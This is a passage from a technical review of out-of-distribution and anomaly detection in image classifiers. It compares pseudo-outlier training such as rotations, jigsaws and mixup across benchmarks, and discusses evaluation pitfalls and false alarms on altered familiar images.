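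*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) uses similar blends for a different purpose, detecting images of known classes that the classifier gets wrong. Outlier exposure makes this harder. In one network on CIFAR-100, it reduced the AUROC for separating correct and incorrect predictions from 88.50% to 86.36%, and two other network designs also got worse. Zhu and colleagues find that outlier exposure groups each class's features more tightly, which brings correctly and wrongly classified images closer together. Zhou and colleagues want tight groups for rejecting new classes, so the two aims conflict. OpenMix adds a reject class and divides each blend's label between that class and the real one, so a blend that is half cat is labelled 50% cat and 50% reject. The reject class helped little with unblended outliers, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the difference between web photographs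 and the borderline images that a classifier gets wrong.

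## Do the detectors recognise novelty unlike their training outliers?

A detector trained on rotated or shuffled photographs must, in use, notice things that are neither rotated nor shuffled. Results for individual methods don't establish whether it can, because each paper chose its own alterations, test images and detection score. A few studies have each compared many alterations or methods.

### When the pseudo-outliers are of the wrong kind

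In *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023) measured how much accuracy a detector loses when its pseudo-outliers differ from the real anomalies. They trained three detectors that use altered copies in different ways. A denoising autoencoder learns to turn an altered copy back into the original, and treats an image as anomalous if its reconstruction differs greatly from it. DeepSAD learns to place normal images near a central point and altered copies far from it, then scores a new image by its distance from that point. The third detector predicts which alteration was applied, as Golan and El-Yaniv's does.

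The study covers 420 detection tasks and 13 alterations, including rotation, flips, blur, pasted patches and changed colours. In 360 tasks, one class of digits, clothing, house numbers or CIFAR-10 photographs is normal and another class from the same dataset is anomalous. In the other 60, the researchers made the anomalies themselves by blanking out a patch, flipping the image vertically or inverting the colours. Because they knew how each of these anomalies was made, they could judge directly how well it matched the alteration used in training. They call the match perfect if training and test use the same operation, and high if the two operations belong to one family, as rotations and flips do.

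Averaging their CIFAR-10 results over the three operations gives these AUROCs:

| Detector | Same operation in training and test | Different operation |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising autoencoder | 93.6% | 70.0% |
| DeepSAD | 94.9% | 65.5% |
| Naming the alteration | 91.7% | 64.1% |

Scores fall by 24 to 29 points when the novelty differs from the training outliers. The worst case was a network trained to recognise blanked-out patches. It scored 79.7% on images with such patches and between 50% and 51% on flipped images, inverted images and new classes, so it had learned nothing useful beyond finding a black patch.

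Training on unsuitable pseudo-outliers can also be worse than using none. When the anomalies had missing patches, three alterations that change a small region improved the autoencoder, but nine of the other ten made it significantly worse than one trained without altered copies. The patches missing from the anomalies averaged 19% of the image's width. Removing patches of up to 40% in training helped, but removing patches of 60% or more did harm.

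A detector can do well on average and still get worse at detecting particular anomalies. With airplanes as the normal class, training on rotated copies made DeepSAD better at detecting birds, frogs and deer but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which had been among the easier classes without rotation. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the ground in pictures of cars and trucks already distinguishes them from airplanes, and that rotated airplanes shift the detector's focus to other pictures with sky. CSI, the contrastive method with rotated negatives, shows a similar pattern. When Tack and colleagues trained it on airplanes, its AUROC was 98.4% against cats and 95.8% against birds, but 79.6% against ships and 74.1% against cars. They don't report results for these pairs without rotation, so rotation may not be the cause.

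Sometimes a new class happens to look like the altered training data. With 6 as the normal house-number digit and 9 as the anomaly, training on rotated copies raised the autoencoder's AUROC from 54.9% to 90.3%. The network had learned to turn upside-down 6s upright, so it converted each 9 into a 6, and the large difference between input and output marked the 9 as an anomaly.

### Did researchers choose with the answers in hand?

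In their paper's subtitle, Yoo and colleagues say that "cherry-picked self-supervision" is creating an illusion of success in unsupervised anomaly detection. Engineers are supposed to choose alterations or outlier collections without using labelled anomalies, yet published work often uses different ones for different test sets without justifying the choice. Yoo and colleagues cite a comparison that used CutMix pseudo-outliers on every dataset except three medical ones, for which it used real medical images. They also criticise outlier-exposure studies for using 80 Million Tiny Images, a superset of CIFAR-10, when testing on CIFAR-10, and a superset of ImageNet when testing on ImageNet.

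This is evidence of choices that suit the test data, but it doesn't prove that anyone consulted test labels in a given case. The incentive to do so is large. For small defects in industrial products, the study quotes an earlier result of 90.9% for cut-and-paste patches and 73.1% for rotation. A researcher who tried both on the test set and reported the better one would score almost 18 points higher than with rotation alone.

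One reply is that photographs of objects have enough in common for a single choice of alteration to work nearly everywhere. People photograph most things upright, so an engineer could choose rotation once, without looking at any anomalies. The 360 tasks with real classes support this. Rotation and flips were the best alterations for both the autoencoder and DeepSAD, and the ranking of alterations hardly changed across 16 variations of the autoencoder's settings.

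CSI provides a separate test of the reply. Tack and colleagues chose rotation by comparing transformations on CIFAR-10, so their CIFAR-10 results can't answer the charge, but they then used it unchanged on other datasets. With labelled ImageNet-30 as the ID data, adding rotated copies to supervised contrastive learning improved detection on all eight OOD datasets, even though these were quite different from one another. The gains ranged from 1.6 points (textures) to 7.1 points (birds).

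The reply fails for other kinds of data. Rotation hurt performance when the familiar images were textures, and it is a poor choice for detecting small defects, because they leave the object upright. It also lowered near-OOD performance on CIFAR-100, even though most objects there are upright.

The alignment theory also has a gap when the anomalies are a new class. For artificial anomalies, one can check whether the operation that made them matches the one that made the pseudo-outliers, but nobody has an independent measure of how closely a rotated horse resembles a deer. Yoo and colleagues treat the alignment for new classes as unknown, and infer from rotation's success that rotated images resemble some of the anomalies. That may be true, but it means the theory can explain a result on new classes only after the fact.

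### Test images with flaws of their own

A detector can also look better than it is because the test images contain an unintended cue. For years, many papers tested CIFAR-10 detectors on shrunken copies of LSUN scenes and ImageNet photographs. Tack and colleagues noticed that a faulty resizing operation had left artificial noise in both sets. To find out how much this mattered, they built a detector that knows nothing about objects. It measures the roughness of an image,

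TV(x) = Σ (x_i − x_j)²

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels, and scores the image by how far its roughness is from the training average. A row of pixels with values 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 has a roughness of 0.03, while 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 gives 0.57.

They then made new versions of both sets with correct resizing. These are the AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as ID data:

| Detector | LSUN, faulty | LSUN, corrected | ImageNet, faulty | ImageNet, corrected |
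|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughness alone | 95.7% | 44.1% | 90.5% | 52.8% |
| Naming rotations, no class labels | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% |
| CSI, no class labels | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary classifier | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| CSI with class labels, upright view | 96.3% | 92.1% | 96.2% | 92.4% |

On the faulty LSUN images, measuring roughness worked better than predicting how images had been rotated. A detector of image artefacts could therefore have been mistaken for one of the best novelty detectors available.

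The ordinary classifier's score fell less on the corrected images than that of any method trained on rotated copies. With class labels, CSI's lead over the classifier shrank from 5.6 to 4.6 points on LSUN and from 7.9 to 5.0 on ImageNet. CSI therefore kept much of its lead, but the faulty images had exaggerated it. The corrected sets also contain different photographs, so better resizing may not explain the whole change. The corrected ImageNet set draws on 26 classes instead of 200.

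The same roughness score reached 85.9% on house numbers, whose images have no such fault. House numbers differ in roughness from CIFAR-10 photographs, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a detector recognises new objects. On CIFAR-100, roughness alone gave 52.1%, close to guessing.

The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), already partly addressed this problem by separating near-OOD from far-OOD images. For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues dropped the faulty LSUN and ImageNet sets. They also reviewed the test data in more than 100 papers and found that most of it was far-OOD, where a change of style can reveal that an image is OOD.

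### Results under a common protocol

Zhang and colleagues trained the CIFAR and ImageNet-200 networks three times per method, with the same small architecture. Their CIFAR-10 results, as AUROC, were:

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Ordinary classifier, nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% |
| CSI | 89.5% | 92.0% |
| Naming rotations | 92.7% | about 96% |
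| MixOE (blends with real outliers) | 88.7% | 91.9% |
| Outlier exposure with real images | 94.8% | 96.0% |

The nearest-neighbour score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images and needs no special training. It did better than CSI on both groups, which makes CSI's gain over MSP less impressive. Naming rotations did much better and came close to using real outliers.

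The results change with more classes. ImageNet-200 contains 200 ImageNet classes. Its near-OOD test images come from SSB-hard, which contains 980 other categories from the full ImageNet collection, and NINCO, a smaller set that researchers checked by hand.

| Method on ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary classifier, nearest neighbours | 81.6% | 93.2% |
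| Naming rotations | 81.6% | 92.6% |
| RegMixup, MSP | 84.1% | 90.8% |
| Outlier exposure with real images | 84.8% | 89.0% |

Rotation now helps only on far-OOD images, and the nearest-neighbour score detects those slightly better without any pseudo-outliers. RegMixup, which blends images and averages their labels, gains less than a point on either near-OOD or far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, CSI's far-OOD AUROC was 66.3%, compared with 77.8% for MSP. This may reflect poor training more than a fault in the idea, since CSI's network classified only 61.6% of familiar images correctly, compared with 77.3% for ordinary training.

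Detectors trained on real outliers also depend on how closely the test images match those outliers. Outlier exposure had the best near-OOD score on CIFAR-100, 88.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between its training outliers, which came from ImageNet, and one of the two test sets, Tiny ImageNet. The large gap that Wan and colleagues found between the two sets supports this. On the other set, CIFAR-10, which resembles the training outliers less, the method was no better than the ordinary classifier that Mohseni and colleagues tested on the same pair of datasets. On the far-OOD images of ImageNet-200, it did slightly worse than MSP. Replacing altered copies with real photographs therefore changes the detector's bias, usually to one that is more useful for object photographs.

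The best near-OOD result on the full ImageNet came from ordinary augmentation. AugMix blends several altered versions of a photograph and keeps its label, so the network learns to ignore the alterations. It reached 82.2% when combined with ASH, a score that removes some of the network's internal activations and rescales the rest. Training the network to name rotations reached 76.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more varied training images make the network rely more on features tied to the object, so that an unfamiliar picture activates it less. If so, teaching a network to ignore alterations can improve detection more than teaching it to reject or name them, at least with 1,000 classes.

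Later comparisons have not filled these gaps. *RankOOD* (2025) still has no figures for CSI on its ImageNet-scale benchmark. *BootOOD*, which trains on synthetic outliers, reports strong results on both near-OOD and far-OOD images for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, so at least one recent method of this general kind appears to work on all three datasets. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026) fixes the architecture and varies only the training objective, among four common supervised ones. A comparison of pseudo-outliers would benefit from the same design.

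### The score matters as well as the training

A method's rank also depends on which detection score is computed from the network's output. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested each of 56 ImageNet networks with 21 scores on eight OOD datasets. The networks shared an architecture but were trained differently, and none was trained specifically for OOD detection. The study therefore covers mixup and CutMix as ordinary augmentation with averaged labels, but not outlier exposure with altered copies.

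Detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of standard training, and declined slightly above that. Krumpl and colleagues found that strong regularisation, including mixup and CutMix, compresses the network's features and narrows the range of its largest raw output, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. This is consistent with Pinto and colleagues' finding that mixup harmed detection on CIFAR-10.

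In one analysis, the kind of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of network and score accounted for 21%, far more than either the network or the score alone. For example, RegMixup on ImageNet-200 raised the near-OOD AUROC from 83.3% to 84.1% with MSP but lowered it from 82.4% to 79.4% with ASH. A paper that tests its pseudo-outliers with only one score may therefore report a good result that would not hold with other scores.

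Krumpl and colleagues also tested whether scores respond to novelty or only to difficulty. They compared OOD images with the ID images that the network classified correctly, and then with those it misclassified. The average AUROC of MSP fell from 90.7% to 67.7%, so MSP often fails to separate hard familiar images from new ones. GRAM, a score based on statistics from many layers of the network, had an average AUROC of 89.7% in both comparisons. The same test on networks trained with pseudo-outliers would show whether the altered copies had taught them to recognise novelty or only to be less confident about difficult images.

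### Beside large pretrained models

Most experiments on pseudo-outliers train a small network from scratch on one dataset. Engineers can now start from a network already trained on a vast collection of images without class labels, such as CLIP or DINOv2. Zhang and colleagues compared both with an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same size. CLIP, without further training, was much better on far-OOD images and gave mixed results on near-OOD ones. DINOv2, with a simple linear classifier on top, was better in every comparison.

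*Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports AUROCs for the full ImageNet, averaged over four OOD datasets. DINOv2 reached 92.2% with a nearest-neighbour score but only 84.7% with its largest raw output, so the choice of score mattered here too. CLIP reached 90.8% with a score much like MSP. CSI had 86.5% in the ImageNet results listed in *Local Background Features Matter*, though with a different network. Larger models also seem to do better. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three sizes of DINOv3, the next model in the series, without retraining it. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, both scores tested improved as the model grew. The paper resizes its images with a procedure that avoids artefacts like those in the old LSUN set.

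These models' training collections are so large and varied that they probably include many of the classes a benchmark counts as new. A CIFAR-10 classifier has not been trained on apples, but DINOv2 probably has, and it only has to represent them differently from airplanes and trucks. This is useful in practice, but it makes the comparison with pseudo-outliers uneven. The advantage may shrink for subjects that are rare on the web, such as a factory's own parts.

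Pseudo-outliers may still be worth adding to a pretrained model. *LoCoOp*, which trains CLIP's prompts using background regions as outliers, reached 92.7% on ImageNet with 16 labelled images per class, about two points above the CLIP figure here. This is only weak evidence, because the difference could come from the labelled images instead of the background outliers.

### Tests that separate novelty from alteration

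An experimenter can check for transformation spotting by training a detector with one alteration and testing it on others. Yoo and colleagues in effect ran this test with their artificial anomalies, and they also tested the same networks on new CIFAR-10 classes. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average AUROC on artificial anomalies that the network didn't train on, and the second is the AUROC on new classes. "Combined geometric" means rotation, flips and shifts together, so its first number leaves out flips.

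| Training alteration | Autoencoder | DeepSAD | Naming the alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanked-out patch | 62%, 60% | 57%, 59% | 51%, 51% |
| Vertical flip | 77%, 69% | 73%, 69% | 74%, 78% |
| Inverted colours | 70%, 69% | 67%, 70% | 68%, 75% |
| Combined geometric | 77%, 62% | 82%, 68% | 82%, 86% |

For the network that names the alteration, versions that are better at detecting unfamiliar alterations are also better at detecting new classes. The combined geometric version was the best at detecting new classes. It also detected inverted colours with an AUROC of 88.1%, although it had never trained on a colour change, so it can't have relied only on spotting rotations or shifts. For the other two detectors, the test identifies the worst alteration but doesn't rank the rest. The autoencoder with combined geometric alterations, for example, did well on unfamiliar alterations and poorly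 on new classes. Failing this test is therefore a clear warning, but passing it is only weak evidence that a detector will recognise new classes, at least on a sample of four alterations.

A more direct test uses new classes whose images have the same source and processing as the familiar ones. Researchers often run it by hiding some classes of a dataset or by testing CIFAR-10 detectors on CIFAR-100, whose images come from the same web collection. On this pair, CSI reached 89.2% without class labels and a detector trained to identify rotations reached 79.0%, while a score based only on image roughness was close to chance. Simple differences in image quality therefore can't explain either result, and neither can a classifier's uncertainty between known classes, since both detectors were trained without labels.

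When trained on a single CIFAR-10 class, CSI detected some other classes poorly. Trained on cats, it had an AUROC of 67.0% against dogs, and trained on deer, 69.0% against horses. The animals in each pair share a posture, so a network that can tell which way up a deer is can easily do the same for a horse, which makes the horse harder to detect as novel. It is harder to explain why CSI detected trucks with an AUROC of 95.0% when trained on cars, but reached only 72.3% on cars when trained on trucks.

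Data from matching sources can still differ in their statistics, so it would be sensible to run a roughness score on every test set first. The score takes almost no computing time, and Tack and colleagues' results show that it can reveal a lot.

The remaining test applies one alteration to both familiar and new images. Suppose a detector trained against jigsaws responds only to the seams, while another responds only to the object and can still recognise it in a jigsaw. Their AUROCs would be:

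| ID images | OOD images | Detects only seams | Detects only new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 50% | 100% |
| Jigsaw | Jigsaw | 50% | 100% |
| Whole | Jigsaw | 100% | 100% |
| Jigsaw | Whole | 0% | 100% |

Real detectors would fall between the two. The second row is the useful addition because both sides contain seams, so a detector can't use them to tell the sides apart. The alteration must be mild enough to leave the objects recognisable, or even a perfect detector would fail. In the last row, a low score means the detector raises false alarms on altered familiar images.

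CSI's scoring covers part of this test because it compares rotated test images, familiar or new, with training images rotated by the same angle. Summing these comparisons gave an AUROC of 93.3%, compared with 91.3% for a single view, so the rotated images seem to carry information about the object as well as the angle. But the higher score also averages over random crops, and Tack and colleagues don't report each angle separately. None of the main studies of classifiers trained to reject jigsaws, erased objects or blends reports all four rows. The test can be run on altered copies of the existing test images without retraining.

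## Do these detectors wrongly reject familiar objects in unusual conditions?

Some pseudo-outliers are made by rotating training images or adding noise to them, but a tilted camera or a poor sensor can have the same effects on ordinary photographs. A classifier trained to treat rotated or noisy cats as outliers may therefore abstain on a tilted or grainy picture of a real cat. A test can't reveal this problem if all its images of familiar objects are clean and upright.

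Suppose, with illustrative rates, that a system receives 1,000 images of familiar classes, 100 of them rotated. An ordinary detector rejects 5% of all the images, or 50. After being trained to treat rotated copies as outliers, the detector rejects 5% of the 900 upright images, or 45, and 60% of the rotated ones, or 60. Total rejections rise from 50 to 105, although the rate on upright images hasn't changed. To get back to 50, the engineer would have to loosen the threshold, and the detector would then accept more images of new classes.

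### Is it an error to reject a tilted cat?

Whether it is wrong to reject a familiar object depends on the detector's purpose. *ImageNet-OOD* contrasts new-class detection, where the detector should abstain only on classes missing from the training data, with failure detection, where it should abstain whenever the classifier's answer is wrong.

| Image | Classifier's answer | New-class goal | Failure goal |
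|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted cat | Cat | Accept | Accept |
| Tilted cat | Dog | Accept | Reject |
| Upright cat | Dog | Accept | Reject |
| Apple | Any known class | Reject | Reject |

In the example, all 60 rejections of rotated images are errors under the new-class goal. If the classifier gets half of the rotated images right, and the detector rejects those as often as the ones it gets wrong, then 30 of the 60 rejections are errors under the failure goal and the other 30 prevent wrong answers.

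The new-class goal suits an engineer who collects rejected images to teach the classifier new classes, because tilted cats would clutter the collection. Zhang and colleagues want a blurry dog recognised as a dog, and add that rejecting such pictures wastes the classifier's ability to recognise them. The argument for the failure goal is safety, because a wrong answer does the same damage whether a tilt or a new class caused it. But this goal makes "unfamiliar" depend on the network, so retraining the classifier can stop an image from being an outlier.

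The choice changes the measured performance a great deal. *ImageNet-OOD* tested 13 ordinary ImageNet classifiers on new classes, using four kinds of familiar image for comparison. ViM is a newer detection score that draws on the network's internal features. The figures are average AUROCs:

| Familiar images | MSP, new-class goal | ViM, new-class goal | MSP, failure goal | ViM, failure goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
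| Ordinary photographs | 79.8% | 79.8% | 86.9% | 82.5% |
| Corrupted photographs | 55.5% | 46.4% | 80.8% | 70.7% |
| Pictures in other styles | 48.0% | 35.9% | 76.1% | 67.1% |
| Sketches | 46.4% | 31.8% | 76.8% | 64.7% |

Both scores fall below 50% under the new-class goal when the familiar images are sketches. The detector therefore tends to rate a sketch of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of an unknown one. MSP does much better under the failure goal, which counts rejecting a misclassified sketch as a success.

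Even a moderate change to an image can affect the scores. In one *ImageNet-OOD* example, a network recognises an ostrich with almost 100% confidence. After a zoom, its confidence is still 98%, higher than for 95.3% of the new-class images. But the ViM score, which had ranked the ostrich above 99% of those images, now ranks it above only 61.6%.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2022), in *OOD Augmentation May Be at Odds with Open-Set Recognition*, measured how sensitive a classifier is to tilt. They trained a small vision transformer without any augmentation, then used MSP to separate rotated copies from the originals:

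| Rotation | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 58% | 68% | 82% |
| 45 degrees | 90% | 99% | 97% |
| 90 degrees | 98% | 100% | 92% |

Hand-held cameras can easily tilt an image by 15 degrees. On CIFAR-10, a network that had never been trained to reject anything rated a copy tilted by that amount as more unfamiliar than an original 82% of the time. False alarms on tilted images therefore occur even without pseudo-outliers, and training against rotated copies would worsen this existing weakness.

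### Counting altered images as familiar

Full-spectrum OOD detection tests whether a detector can separate new classes from known ones when the known-class images include both clean and altered ones.

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced the idea with three benchmarks. In the simplest, a network learns handwritten digits, and the familiar test images also include house numbers and digits from another handwriting collection. One set of new-class images, notMNIST, contains letters that resemble the training digits in style. MSP's AUROC against these letters fell from 88.8% to 32.5% when the familiar images included the other digits as well as the original kind. This test is severe because more than half of the familiar images are house numbers, which look very different from the training data.

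Another result from the same paper explains why the standard test missed the problem. A score based only on image style, computed from the averages and spreads of the network's first-layer features, reached 99.8% against the letters in the standard test. It beat MSP without using information about which character the image showed.

The paper's remedy, SEM, subtracts the style:

SEM(x) = log p(features of x) − log p(style of x)

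The features come from the top of the network and reflect both content and style. If content and style are independent, the subtraction leaves only the content. Some invented numbers show how this works:

| Image | log p(features) | log p(style) | SEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 3 | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| 3 on a house | −40 | −25 | −15 |
| Letter in the training style | −30 | −5 | −25 |

The features alone make the house number look stranger than the letter. After the subtraction, the letter scores lowest, as it should.

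SEM uses pseudo-outliers in an unusual way. During fine-tuning, mixup blends train the network to recognize foreign styles, so that the score can discount style more accurately. SEM reached 96.7% against the letters in the full-spectrum digit test, but the blends contributed little of this. They raised the average over the two near-OOD sets from 87.4% to 88.5%. Discounting style also hurts detection when style does reveal an outlier. Against textures in the standard test, SEM reached 77.3%, while MSP reached 99.3%.

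The benefit was smaller on photographs. In a test with CIFAR-10 as the training data, corrupted images and ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes also counted as familiar, and CIFAR-100 images counted as outliers. MSP had an AUROC of 70.2%, and SEM had 74.7%.

Zhang and colleagues built a larger version on ImageNet. They added three groups of familiar images: photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, pictures in other styles, and newly collected photographs of the same classes. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which sorts the classes into broad groups and uses these groups for both classification and detection, fell least, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

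The added images also lowered the classifier's accuracy, from 76.2% on the clean images to 54.4% on the full mixture, so it misclassified nearly half of the images that the test requires a detector to accept. An engineer who wants a detector to catch the classifier's mistakes would want many of those misclassified images rejected, and so wouldn't count the whole drop in AUROC as a fault.

Training the network to ignore alterations improved both accuracy and near-OOD detection. The augmentation AugMix raised accuracy on the mixture to 57.5%. Combined with SHE, a score that compares an image's features with stored features of the training data, AugMix raised the near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in the study. It barely changed SHE's results on far-OOD images.

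### Distorting both sides

Mohseni and colleagues ran a different test, on detectors that include two kinds discussed earlier. They applied the same 15 corruptions at five strengths to familiar and OOD images alike, and measured how much the AUROC fell:

| Detector | How it scores an image | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gram | Distance from feature statistics of the training data | 4.2 points |
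| Mahalanobis | Distance from the training features | 5.2 points |
| Outlier exposure with real images | Class probabilities | Over 14 points |
| Rotation method of Hendrycks and colleagues | Class and rotation probabilities | Over 14 points |

Mohseni and colleagues conclude that distance-based detectors withstand corruption better. Their Mahalanobis result is weaker evidence for this than their Gram result, because they tuned the Mahalanobis detector, but not Gram, on corrupted OOD images.

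These figures measure how well a detector separates familiar images from OOD images when both are equally corrupted, not how often it wrongly rejects familiar ones. Suppose every clean familiar image scores 0.9, every clean OOD image scores 0.5, and the detector rejects anything below 0.8. If noise lowers every score by 0.3, familiar images score 0.6 and OOD images 0.2, so the AUROC stays at 100% even though the detector now rejects every familiar image. If noise instead moves every score to 0.9, the AUROC falls to 50%, but the detector rejects no familiar images.

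The 14-point fall shows that corruption destroys information these detectors rely on. It doesn't show how many noisy cat images they would reject, or that pseudo-outlier training caused the fall. Outlier exposure used real photographs as outliers here, and the rotation method trains a network to predict rotation angles, not to reject noise. Attributing the fall to the training would require running the same test on an ordinary classifier scored by MSP.

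A simple test can measure false alarms directly. The engineer sets the threshold on clean familiar images, keeps it fixed, and counts how many corrupted familiar images the system rejects at each corruption strength. Recording whether the classifier would have named each rejected image correctly also tests the detector against the failure goal. Neither Mohseni and colleagues nor the two full-spectrum studies ran this test on a network trained to reject noisy or shuffled copies, so the size of the problem in the opening example remains unknown.

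### When augmentation goes too far

Training on altered images with their normal labels can prevent false alarms, because the network learns that a tilted cat is still a cat. But if a strong alteration makes an image too unlike the training data, labelling it "cat" may teach the network to accept outliers.

Azizmalayeri and Rohban tested this by hiding four of the ten classes in a dataset and training the small transformer on the other six with different augmentations. Cutout blanks out small squares, while AutoAugment applies a learned mixture of mild changes. The figures are AUROCs for detecting the hidden classes with MSP:

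| Training augmentation | Handwritten digits | House numbers | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 98.5% | 94.2% | 76.8% |
| AutoAugment | 98.0% | 94.4% | 82.0% |
| Flips and rotations | 95.7% | 89.9% | 74.6% |
| AutoAugment, flips and rotations | 94.6% | 86.6% | 79.5% |

Adding flips and rotations to AutoAugment lowered detection on all three datasets, with a drop of 7.8 points on house numbers. Part of the drop on digits probably occurs because flipping a 6 both horizontally and vertically makes it look like a 9. If 9 is a hidden class, the network learns to label 9-like shapes as "6". CIFAR-10 has no such pairs, and detection there fell by 2.5 points.

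Azizmalayeri and Rohban recommend augmentations that add substantial variety to the images but have limited OOD-ness. Too little variety also hurts performance. Cutout had the lowest OOD-ness of the augmentations in the table and did well on digits, but it did much worse than AutoAugment on CIFAR-10, where overfitting is a bigger problem.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *ReSmooth*, keep the strong alterations and soften the labels instead. They first train a network on lightly augmented images and record its classification loss on both these and strongly altered ones. The logarithms of the losses form two overlapping humps, to which they fit two bell curves. For each altered image, the curves give a probability w that it belongs with the ordinary images. A second network then trains on the target

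(1 − a) × (correct label) + a × (even split), where a = α(1 − w)

and α is a constant, usually between 0.3 and 0.5. With ten classes and α = 0.4, a slightly recoloured cat with w = 1 keeps a target of 100% cat. A badly distorted cat with w = 0 gets 64%. Outlier exposure would give the same picture 10%.

For rotations and jigsaws, Wang and colleagues skip the sorting and soften the label of every altered image by the same amount. On CIFAR-100, a small network reached 78.0% accuracy with ordinary training, 76.7% when it also trained on rotated images with full labels, and 78.2% when those labels were softened. Adding jigsaws with full labels made no difference, but softening their labels raised accuracy to 79.6%. These gains are in classification and don't show whether the network detects new classes any better.

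Another of their experiments is relevant to the failure goal. They sorted altered images into mild and severe ones, and kept a severe image only if the first network had recognised its original. A network trained only on mild images classified 48.1% of the severe test images correctly. Training on both kinds raised this to 77.4%, and accuracy on ordinary test images rose slightly, from 79.3% to 79.7%. The classifier could now correctly label many images that a detector might have had good reason to reject.

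False alarms are still possible with softened labels. A network that perfectly matches a 64% target for a distorted cat will abstain on it at any MSP threshold above 0.64.

### Which changes should the network ignore?

*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) proposes a method that treats some alterations as harmless and others as making an input less familiar. The work started from a puzzle in torchvision, a widely used library of trained networks. The newer version of one ImageNet network is more accurate than the old one (80.9% against 76.2%) but worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, with an average AUROC of 72.8% against 83.0% when the largest raw output is used as the score.

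To find the cause, they trained networks on ImageNet-200 with one ingredient of the newer recipe at a time. Blanking out random regions and applying a random colour or shape change hardly affected detection. Mixup and label smoothing, which moves a little of every training label to the other classes, both made it clearly worse. Both methods lower the largest raw output by a greater percentage for familiar images than for OOD ones. If a familiar image's largest output falls by 40%, from 10 to 6, and an OOD image's falls by 20%, from 8 to 6.4, the OOD image ends up with the higher output. This supports the explanation suggested earlier for why mixup did harm on CIFAR-10, that familiar images lose the most confidence.

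Their method, AugRevise, therefore keeps the normal labels for erased and recoloured images and drops label smoothing. Blends keep their averaged labels, but an additional loss pushes their raw outputs below those of the originals. If E(x) is the sum of the exponentials of an image's raw outputs, and t is the share of one image in the blend, the loss is lowest when

E(blend) / E(original) = max(t, 1 − t)

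The network learns to ignore a missing patch and to treat a blend as less familiar the more evenly it mixes two images. An equal blend should reach half the original's value, and a blend that is 90% one image should reach 90% of it. Finally, Xiong and colleagues retrain the last layer on images without the stronger augmentations.

On ImageNet-200, AugRevise raised the average AUROC from 87.0% to 87.9% and accuracy from 86.4% to 87.7%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 80.4% to 83.7% and accuracy from 77.3% to 82.1%. Engineers who already have a network trained with mixup can use AugRevise's last step alone. This step raised the newer torchvision network's AUROC from 72.8% back to 83.1% but lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points. The main comparisons use clean familiar images, so they don't show whether AugRevise reduces false alarms on altered ones.

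AugRevise separates alterations that keep the label from those that mix two labels. This works for blends but not for rotation or noise, which preserve the label at some strengths and make the object unrecognisable at others. SEM treats whatever the first layer's statistics capture as harmless style, which is a poor assumption if the classes are themselves textures. ReSmooth relies on the loss, which is high both for a recognisable cat in an odd pose and for a cat that the alteration has made unrecognisable. On house numbers, Wang and colleagues found that most of the images their method flagged had lost their meaning.

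OOD-ness also doesn't measure whether a transformed image still shows a familiar object, or whether the system's users will submit one like it. Tack and colleagues look for high values when choosing negatives, and Azizmalayeri and Rohban avoid high values when choosing augmentations, so the two rules are compatible. But a 15-degree tilt already scores 82% on CIFAR-10, even though a slightly tilted cat is still a cat. That score is close to the 85% that Tack and colleagues measured for their rotations with a different network and score. A detector for a camera fixed above a conveyor belt may need to report a sideways part, but a sideways photograph is ordinary in a phone app, so the engineer should keep that rotation out of the app's pseudo-outliers.
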